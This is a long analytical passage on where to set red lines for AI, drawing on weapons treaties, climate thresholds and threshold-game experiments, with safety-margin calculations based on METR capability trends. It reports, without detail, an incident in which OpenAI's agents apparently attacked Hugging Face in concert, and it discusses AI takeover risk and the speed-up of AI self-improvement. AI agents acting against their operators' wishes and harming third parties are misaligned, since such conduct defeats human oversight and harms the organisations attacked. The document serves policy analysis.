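Another difference was that few armies had a strong need to blind soldiers permanently, and they could keep every other use of lasers. In 1899 governments also banned dropping explosives from balloons, before aircraft were useful in war. That ban ran for five years, and when it came up for renewal in 1907, Germany and France refused to sign. Within a decade both were bombing cities from the air. Early bans seem to last when armies continue to see little use for the weapon.

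Autonomy is attractive because it lets a drone keep attacking after the enemy jams its radio link and lets one operator manage several drones. Supporters of a ban therefore can't count on the indifference that helped the laser protocol. But no army is yet known to depend on autonomous weapons that hunt people, which gives supporters an advantage that opponents of landmines lacked.

The 1997 mine treaty has also weakened in countries whose armies felt they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew from it between December 2025 and February 2026.

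### Commitment without a threshold

Landmines physically commit people to future harm, because a buried mine can kill for decades after the war ends. States addressed a similar danger in a 1907 convention, which required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A small drone's battery runs out within hours, so it doesn't pose this danger. If every army switched off its autonomous weapons tomorrow, those weapons would harm nobody the next day.

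Governments might therefore become committed to a way of fighting in which machines routinely choose which people to kill. The ICRC warns that emerging patterns of use "may become difficult to reverse". Qubit reports that Cordula Droege, the ICRC's head of international law, said after the conference that without rules it would be much harder to put the genie back in the bottle. Neither warning includes a date or a threshold.

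One possible threshold is the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups and criminal organisations. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons targeting people could reach such groups unless governments prohibit them. These groups would probably ignore a treaty. But they also make improvised mines, and mine casualties still fell after the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, so a ban on autonomous weapons would still be useful if they spread, though less complete.

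Cheap production is a second candidate. Factories already make attack drones in large numbers, and a drone with a camera and AI guidance may need only new software to start choosing its own targets, so any lawful drone of this kind could become a prohibited one. Once that software has leaked, nobody can recall it. However, the ICRC counts the curbing of chemical weapons among the successes of disarmament, although the knowledge of how to make them has been public for a century. Cheap production makes cheating easier and verification more important.

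The most convincing candidate for the point of no return is dependence. Once an army has reorganised around these weapons, with fewer soldiers and no spare operators, giving them up means accepting a weaker defence until it can recruit and retrain. Recent withdrawals from the mine treaty suggest how governments weigh that choice when they feel threatened. Navies probably passed this point long ago with missile defence, because a person can't react quickly enough to an incoming missile. For weapons that target people, Ukraine is the country to watch, since it is short of infantry and wants to use more armed robots.

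Armies' dependence on autonomous weapons builds up gradually and can be reversed with some sacrifice, so it is closer to a "soft" point of no return than to the collapse of an ice sheet. Governments could also measure it by the share of its strikes an army could still carry out if a human had to choose each target. As long as that share is close to 100%, a ban would reduce the army's military capability only slightly. However, armies are unlikely to publish the figure and may not know it.

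The CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons took effect two years and nine months after governments adopted it. If CCW members adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and it moves at the same speed, it will take effect in the second half of 2031, 17 years after the talks began.

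## How far ahead of an AI point of no return a line must sit

A treaty that takes 17 years can still be useful against a weapon that changes slowly, but general AI systems improve much faster. A line meant to prevent an AI point of no return therefore has to leave a margin for all the progress developers make while others notice the problem, argue about it and act. A short calculation gives the size of that margin, though some of its inputs are guesses.

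### The calculation

Suppose researchers can place AI systems on a scale of capability, with the AI point of no return somewhere on it. A safe line has to lie far enough below that point to cover three things:

- **Growth.** Capability keeps rising while people respond. If it doubles every *d* months and the response takes τ months, it grows by a factor of 2^(τ/*d*).
- **Measurement error.** A system may be up to *E* times as capable as its test results indicate.
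- **Threshold uncertainty.** The point of no return may lie at a capability *U* times lower than the best estimate.

These factors multiply, so

highest safe line = best estimate of the point of no return ÷ (*E* × *U* × 2^(τ/*d*)).

The same distance expressed as time is

lead time = τ + *d* × log₂(*E* × *U*),

where log₂ converts a factor into a number of doublings. If the tests and the best estimate are both right, people get the whole lead time. If both are as wrong as the margin allows, they get only τ, which is just enough.

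The best-known evidence on *d* comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every seven months (207 days). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though it later cut some recent scores by up to 20%. In May, AISI put the doubling time at about four months for a stricter version of the horizon that requires 80% success.

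| Doubling time | Growth during a 12-month response | Growth during a 24-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4× | 11.5× |
| 4 months | 8× | 64× |
| 89 days | 17× | 295× |

If the danger began with systems that could do a month of skilled work (about 167 hours), four-month doublings and a 12-month response would put the line at 21 hours, counting growth alone. A 24-month response would put it at 2.6 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists GPT-5 at 3 hours in August 2025, so developers would have reached that line 16 months ago. With 89-day doublings and the same 24-month response, the line would be 34 minutes, which OpenAI's o1 passed in December 2024. The one-month figure is arbitrary, because nobody has shown that any particular task length marks the start of danger.

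### Task length and danger

Time horizons are an indirect measure of danger. One of Kokotajlo's imagined points of no return involves AI that is good at little except persuasion, and such a system could have a short time horizon. A system with a very long time horizon might do nothing more dangerous than write software.

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges: computers score the tasks, no other agents are involved, and resources are seldom scarce. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace workers or pose severe risks. That goes too far here, because the growth factor depends more on the trend than on what a single score means. But the trend could differ for the abilities that matter most. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant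 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the early part of the trend, but today's leading models are well past 30 minutes, where difficulty rises almost in step with the logarithm of human time.

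### The errors

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analyst who posts as ErnestScribbler (2026) examined what happens if METR's human completion times are wrong. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but over a 24-month response, a change of up to 10% either way could turn a growth factor of 64 into anything from 44 to 102. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

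The error can be larger for the newest models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The top of the range is 5.5 times the estimate, which is about ten months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

The choice of success rate matters even more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. A rule that set the line at "a horizon of four hours" without specifying the success rate would be open to readings that differ by more than a year of progress.

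We have no evidence for *U* comparable to the published ranges for tipping thresholds, but a factor of ten is a plausible placeholder. With *E* at 2.3, *U* at 10, four-month doublings and a 12-month response, the line has to sit a factor of 184 below the best estimate of the point of no return, which gives a lead time of 30 months. For a 24-month response, the factor is nearly 1,500.

Growth becomes the largest term once the response takes longer than *d* × log₂*U*. If *U* is ten, that is 23 months with 207-day doublings, 13 months with four-month doublings and 10 months with 89-day doublings. If people can respond faster than this, they gain more by studying where the threshold lies than by speeding up their response further.

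### The same sum for climate

Global temperature is rising in nearly a straight line, so the parts of a climate safety margin add rather than multiply. At the current rate of 0.27 °C per decade, the temperature would rise 0.54 °C during a 20-year response, or about half that if emissions fell steadily over those years.

The threshold term is larger. The central estimate for Greenland's threshold is 1.5 °C and the bottom of its range is 0.8 °C, a difference of 0.7 °C. Measurement adds 0.33 °C, because current human-caused warming is estimated at 1.37 °C but could be as high as 1.7 °C. All three terms add up to 1.57 °C. Subtracting that from Greenland's central estimate puts the line slightly below the pre-industrial temperature, so industrial societies could never have adopted it. That line is too strict because it assumes that every error goes the wrong way at once. If the threshold and measurement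 errors are independent, they combine to about 0.77 °C, and after subtracting the remaining term as well, the line is roughly 0.2 °C above pre-industrial.

| | Climate (Greenland, 20-year response) | AI (four-month doublings, 12-month response) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during the response | 0.54 °C, or 20 years | 8×, or 12 months |
| Threshold uncertainty | 0.7 °C, or 26 years | 10× (assumed), or 13 months |
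| Measurement error | 0.33 °C, or 12 years | 2.3×, or 5 months |
| If the response takes twice as long | Growth term doubles, to 1.08 °C | Growth term is squared, to 64× |

The last row shows the main difference between the two problems. If a government delays climate policy by 20 years, the delay adds about half a degree of warming, which is serious but can be estimated beforehand. After a one-year delay on AI policy, it faces systems eight times as capable on this measure, when it wasn't sure how dangerous the earlier ones were.

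### How long people take

The fastest response on record in this area was OpenAI's to the attack on Hugging Face. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

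Measuring the pace of AI research takes longer. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its findings on 5 November. The evidence included internal models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders learned how capable the first of these models was up to four months after it finished training, and only because Anthropic had invited METR in.

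*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why an international safety report was updated before its next annual edition. Between January and August 2025, the length of task that the best systems could complete grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Governments are slower still. Business Standard reports that on 23 November 2026 Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. Treaties usually take longer. Even the successful ozone treaty took effect in January 1989, about 44 months after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole.

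| Step | Time | Growth with 207-day doublings | Growth with four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | 9 days | 1.03× | 1.05× |
| METR assesses Anthropic's pace and publishes | 85 days | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| UN framework, if members meet Guterres's deadline | 12 months | 3.4× | 8× |
| Blinding-laser protocol, adoption to entry into force | 33 months | 29× | 300× |
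| Ozone treaty, discovery of the hole to entry into force | 44 months | 89× | 2,000× |

A response that included METR's 85 days, a year of negotiation and 33 months of ratification would take four years. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. A line set 4,000 times below the danger level would be useless because ordinary, harmless systems would already be past it.

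Governments therefore have to negotiate before anyone reaches the line. If they have already agreed how to respond to a breach, τ shrinks to the time needed to detect it and carry out the response. If τ is 85 days, the growth factor is only 1.6, and uncertainty about the threshold becomes the largest term, as it is for the climate.

The Hugging Face case also shows a gap in the formula. Capability barely grew in nine days, but the attack was over in three. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Once a system is acting against people's wishes, the time that matters is how long it needs to finish. If a future group of agents needed only three days to do something irreversible, a week's delay in finding them would be too long, no matter how far below the threshold the line had been set. A line on capability works only if people stop at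 it before such a system exists.

### Margins in company and EU rules

AI companies once stated their safety margins in numbers. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and at least every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, with early-warning tests designed to leave a safety buffer between rounds.

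These intervals limit how much capability can grow unobserved, so they cover the detection part of τ but not the time a company needs to act on a bad result. Their weakness is the unit they are measured in. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a buffer measured in raw computing power would not have accounted for it. Effective compute is supposed to include better algorithms, but each company has to estimate their contribution itself.

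Anthropic's 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but allowed six months of other improvements between full assessments. In February 2026 the company rebuilt the policy around safety roadmaps and public risk reports. One of its current lines is defined directly by results. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one.

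The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a safety margin but gives no figure. Signatories must define tiers of risk and decide which are acceptable. Their margin has to allow for changes in the source of a risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment, for limits in the assessment, such as tests that fail to draw out what a model can do, and for safeguards that people circumvent. These allowances include the growth and measurement terms of the formula. The code also calls for signatories to estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. That estimate and a realistic figure for τ would be enough to calculate a lead time. But each company chooses its own tiers and margin, so two signatories could set very different distances and both comply.

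### The argument for a line at self-improvement

Everything so far assumes that *d* stays the same during the response. That assumption fails if AI systems do more and more of the research that produces the next systems.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that capability doubles in four months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months since the line | Growth if doublings stay at four months | Growth if each doubling is 10% faster |
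|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8× | 10× |
| 24 | 64× | 400× |
| 36 | 512× | 3,800,000× |

In the first year the two columns are so close that a tester would struggle to tell them apart, but by the third year the difference is enormous. The doublings in the faster column add up to a finite total of 40 months, after which capability would be infinite, but something such as chips, data or time for experiments would run short first. If people respond to the faster column as though it were the slower one, any fixed margin will eventually be too small.

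This is the strongest reason to think that a line at self-replication comes too late. A replication test applies to a finished model, and a developer whose research is speeding up may have finished the next model before the results are in. Rodriguez makes a similar point about testing in general, that each round of improvement leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build its successor. A line on self-improvement would restrict the process that shortens *d*. The formula gives usable answers while the doubling time is stable. Brakel's statement supports countries pressing companies for immediate limits, and notes that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, is among those who want the same.

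METR's November report is the best evidence that the process has begun. METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, measured on the company's version of a general capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the rate has doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and calls that share very uncertain. METR found no major bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding because its view changed several times during the investigation.

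Many specialists did not expect this speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

By this reasoning, a line set at a doubled pace of progress, like Anthropic's, is late. If progress runs twice as fast, *d* halves, and the growth factor over a 12-month response rises from 8 to 64. Measurement error makes the line later still. The top of METR's interval is about 1.5 times its central estimate, so anyone who wants to be fairly sure the true pace has not doubled has to act when the measured pace reaches about 1.4 times the original. Anthropic's September estimate, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, was at least 1.5 times.

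METR (2026) had warned of a related error in May. It reviewed Anthropic's February case that its models posed little risk of this kind and found that Anthropic had neglected how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. A line set at full automation would come after much of the acceleration it was meant to prevent.

### The case against that line

The practical objection is that nobody can say precisely where ordinary assistance ends. Programmers have long used computers to build better computers. At Anthropic, people still direct the work, and AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence, since one person's speed-up does not translate directly into a speed-up for the whole company.

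OpenAI's figures are also mixed. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Whether a company had crossed the line could depend on which of these figures a regulator used as "the share of research that AI does."

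Publishing the evidence needed to check the line can also help rival developers go faster, whereas publishing a country's emissions does not help its neighbours emit more. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but he argues in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good reason to keep technical details from the public, but not from inspectors sworn to secrecy.

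The acceleration may also be partly an artefact. METR notes that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and that the earlier rate used for comparison may have been unusually low. It adds that the estimate could prove too small if AI takes over more research tasks.

Developers can measure self-improvement roughly, and the measurements are getting better. OpenAI says laboratories should have to track and publicly report indicators of it. If outsiders calculated a mandatory figure for the pace of progress in the same way at every company, governments would have a measure closer to the annual carbon accounts than any now available for an AI red line. At METR's current precision, that figure could support a line at 1.4 but not one at 1.1.

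### Christiano's case for slowing now

Paul Christiano thinks there is no time left to build up to a line slowly. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, ran safety work at the US government's AI agency until this year, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He thinks the odds would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He says all such numbers are subjective, because there is no model or set of past cases from which to calculate them.

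He also gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown, at about one in three, and the risk of losing control within a year at closer to 10% than 1%. He had changed his mind because of AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of the figures from Anthropic and METR.

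Christiano's argument rests on the response time, and he does not claim that the worst outcome is close to certain. He thinks today's methods of risk assessment would probably not detect trouble in time, and that companies' security is too weak to stop someone from stealing a dangerous model while its developer holds it back. He wants a slowdown now so that companies and governments can build the means to stop later. In the formula, slowing lengthens *d*, and people can use the time gained to shorten τ.

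This is also why he would not simply wait for a well-placed line. A company that stops earlier has less to protect from theft. If it stops only after building a very capable system and a rival steals that system, the pause makes things worse.

In October, Christiano told reporters that AI systems humans could not overcome might be 6 to 18 months away (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*). That would be between April 2027 and April 2028. If UN members meet Guterres's deadline, they will have a framework in November 2027, in the middle of that period, and it would still have to take effect.

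His record does not settle whether he is right. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The milestones in his earlier and current forecasts are defined differently, but the change is large for a few years. His earlier caution is evidence that he does not always predict imminent disaster. The change also shows how far an expert's estimate of the threshold can move, and *U* has to cover that movement. Mowshowitz agrees with most of his argument but, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, calls a point of no return in 2027 realistic "although unlikely".

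### Those who expect no threshold, or a later one

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI forecasts, reject the idea that there is a threshold to measure from. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden impacts. They compare AI to electricity, which changed the economy over decades as firms reorganised around it. In their view, AI's impact is limited by how fast people adopt it, which does not double every four months.

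Their argument is convincing about the economy. It also fits one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, in which AI becomes too profitable to restrain, because that kind of dependence grows at the pace of adoption. It fits self-improvement less well, because the companies doing the research are also the first to use the results. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't depend on customers adopting them either. METR's new results give better support to Kapoor's more specific objection, that models remain weak at open-ended tasks. If judgement about which experiments to run turns out to be the bottleneck, research will speed up much less than individual programmers' productivity suggests.

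Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that AI is improving but thinks the benchmarks are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that OpenAI's agents, at an 80% success rate on real research work, handle much shorter tasks than the METR trend implies, and that the gap widened between June and October.

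OpenAI's figures suggest that progress on real tasks is still fairly quick at lower success rates. In October agents completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. At a fixed success rate, task length therefore more than doubled in seven months. That is consistent with a doubling time somewhat under seven months, which is slower than the METR trend since 2024 but no slower than the long-run trend.

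If Naam is right that the doubling time is 207 days, a 24-month response requires a growth factor of 11.5 instead of 64, so the line can sit more than five times closer to the point of no return. The uncertainties in *E* and *U* remain. A return to the older trend would also not undo the jump in capability since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online forum post, calculates that two years of doublings every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, equivalent to skipping two years ahead.

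Christiano told a Toronto audience that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown in AI development in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

### If the line is too early

A line placed ten times too low stops developers 3.3 doublings before they need to stop. That is 13 months of progress with four-month doublings, or 23 months with 207-day doublings. If governments lift the restriction once they have better evidence, the main harm is a delay of about that length in whatever the next systems would have done. That harm could be considerable. In the past year AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, and Dario Amodei argues that more autonomous systems in drug discovery could save lives. If a medicine arrives 13 months late, the deaths it would have prevented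 in that time are irreversible too.

Slowing the development of more powerful AI would let people keep the chatbots they already have, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, and businesses have barely begun to use them. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes Kokotajlo's plan for a slowdown, under which economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo expects extremely rapid progress without a slowdown, so these figures are no guide for readers who don't.

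Narayanan and Kapoor would object to an early line for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that restricting who may build advanced AI concentrates it in a few companies and governments, which makes society more fragile. They would rather work on resilience, such as better defences against hacking. An early line also makes later lines less credible. The Beijing line on self-replication already covers models that people run at home without harm, and if developers crossed a second line without visible consequences, a third would be harder to defend.

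Capability may also jump after a pause if companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips, because they will have far more computing power when they resume. The doubling time could then be shorter than the one people used to set the line. To avoid this, a limit has to cover chips or research methods as well as training runs, which makes it more expensive and harder to verify.

Whether it is worse to set the line too early or too late depends mostly on how likely a point of no return is. Someone who accepts Christiano's 10% estimate for the coming year has good reason to give up 13 months of progress to reduce that risk, while someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that no such point exists would gain nothing from the delay. A government unsure who is right can still start by measuring the pace of AI research and agreeing in advance how to respond, since both shorten τ without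 stopping anyone's work. If capability doubles every four months, each month cut from τ lets the line sit 19% higher.

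## Whether a line set in advance holds when it is reached

Agreeing on a response in advance saves time only if people then carry it out. By the time anyone reaches the line, stopping is expensive. Each government or company would rather the others stopped first, because it benefits from prevention whoever pays for it. Economists call this free riding.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has shown that a catastrophic threshold can remove this temptation, but normally only if everyone knows where the threshold is.

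### A game with four countries

In a simple model with four identical countries, each unit of emissions a country cuts costs it 1. If the four together cut too little, a catastrophe costs each of them 15.

Suppose four countries each stand to lose 15 units in a catastrophe, and all of them know that 20 units of cuts in total will prevent it and anything less will not. If three countries cut 5 units each, the fourth will too, because cutting 5 is better than losing 15. It can't free ride, because without its share the catastrophe happens anyway. The countries could also get stuck at zero, since none of them would cut 20 alone to avoid losing 15. But they all prefer the outcome in which each cuts 5, so they face a coordination problem, like agreeing which side of the road to drive on, and a treaty can assure each country that the others will act.

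Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere from 10 to 30 units, with every value equally likely. The countries can be certain of safety if each cuts 7.5, which is still only half the 15 each would lose in a catastrophe. But each unit a country cuts costs it 1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth only 0.75 to that country. If one country cuts nothing while the others each cut 7.5, it saves 7.5 and accepts an expected loss of 5.6. The other countries face the same choice, so none of them cuts and the catastrophe is certain.

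| What the countries know about the threshold | Each country's share of a safe total | Expected loss if one country cuts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It is 20 | 5 | 15 |
| It is between 15 and 25 | 6.25 | 9.4 |
| It is between 10 and 30 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

A country does its share when the last figure in its row is larger than the one before it. In this game, cooperation fails if the range is wider than 15 units, which is the loss from the catastrophe divided by the cost of a unit. If the loss were 30 instead of 15, countries could still cooperate with a range twice as wide.

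Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, worked this out for a model in which emission cuts also reduce gradual damage. When the threshold is known and the loss from crossing it is large enough, he writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference, because countries can weigh the average loss.

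Barrett also reworked an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players received €40 each and had to put a total of €120 into a common pot over ten rounds. If they fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Only five of ten groups succeeded, which he attributes to a rule against talking. He calculated that a treaty would have held, because a player who pulled out would have ended up with €4 instead of €20. The other five would do best to contribute €84 between them, and the player who left would find it just worthwhile to add the remaining €36.

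### In the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg without telling them it concerned climate. The students played in groups of ten and contributed by buying poker chips. Each could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip the group bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged personal contributions, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version of the game.

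| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The two groups that failed with a known threshold each failed because a single player gave far less than promised. When only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed 166 chips on average and pledged 158, but bought only 77.

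In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how uncertain a threshold can be before cooperation fails. They kept the payoffs the same and varied the range of possible thresholds around 150 chips. By the same reasoning as in the four-country game, cooperation should fail once that range is wider than 15.8 chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
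|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results change at the point the theory predicts. The remaining six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they are probably the same groups. If so, the second study adds three new conditions but does not independently replicate the first.

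*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), a later study by other researchers, found a weaker effect. In the experiment, 240 people in Australia received $40 each and played in groups of six over ten rounds. If a group missed its threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining money. When the players knew the threshold was $120, nine of ten groups raised that much. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, three of ten did, though the groups raised $101 on average.

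Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. When it narrowed the range to $84–156, four of ten groups reached $120, barely more than the three that did so without a warning. When it narrowed the range to $108–132, seven of ten did, but with so few groups the increase from three could be due to chance. Only two of those ten groups raised the $132 that guaranteed safety, which cost $22 a player.

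Real warnings may also come too late to help. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI said in its first report that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

### What students can show about states

The experiments leave out most of the ways governments differ from students. Politicians answer to voters, parties and industries, and *Elite decisionmaking and international law* notes that they don't make decisions in isolation, as people do in a laboratory, and are very hard to recruit for experiments. In *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) came a little closer to real politics by having teams of three elect a delegate to play for them. Delegates gave less when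 their teammates could also tell them how much to give, because they paid more attention to the lower of the two suggestions. If governments respond to their most reluctant supporters in the same way, the laboratory results are too optimistic.

Other differences favor cooperation. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments each player is one of ten equals, but *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that the world may be unable to stay below a threshold without a few large emitters, such as China and the United States. Each of them would then have much less reason to free ride if it expected enough others to act, though uncertainty about the threshold weakens this effect too. States also have far more at stake than the €15 in the experiments, and a larger potential loss lets cooperation survive a wider range of uncertainty about the threshold.

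AI resembles the large-emitter case in that two countries hold most of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% and China about 15%. But the uncertainty is greater for AI. The students knew the range and that every value in it was equally likely, whereas nobody has a defensible range for the AI point of no return. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find groups do worse when they don't know the probabilities, while others find no significant effect.

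Campaigners for AI red lines tend to assume they face the easier kind of problem. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* say an agreement is feasible because even rival governments "share a common interest in avoiding disasters". The students in Magdeburg also had a common interest in avoiding catastrophe, but none of their groups avoided it once the range was 20 chips wide or more.

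### What became of 1.5 °C

Governments have behaved much like the groups that did not know their threshold. Their pledges would deliver at most a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2035 to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and current policies fall short of many of those pledges.

The 1.5 °C limit gained stronger legal status as warming approached it. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly at the urging of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges unanimously held that countries have legal duties to protect the climate. They treated 1.5 °C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal and found that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition. A government that fails to act, for example by continuing to subsidise fossil fuels, may be breaking international law and could owe compensation.

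The court's advisory opinion is the closest the limit has come to having a penalty, but such opinions do not bind governments. The court can settle a dispute between two countries only if both accept its jurisdiction. The Paris Agreement requires its own compliance committee to be "non-punitive".

UNEP already expected an overshoot when the climate conference met in Antalya in November 2026. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the last draft of the main agreement, the "Antalya Pact", acknowledged that temperatures were projected to pass 1.5 °C and that countries needed to limit the size and length of the overshoot, but it did not mention fossil fuels. The pact failed after almost 50 hours of overtime, so the conference ended without a joint statement reaffirming the limit.

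Accounts differ on why the Antalya pact failed at COP31. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group of countries blocking any language on fossil fuels, and a majority refusing a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weaknesses on finance. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, Turkish officials told the press that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels, and that the EU then objected to trade provisions.

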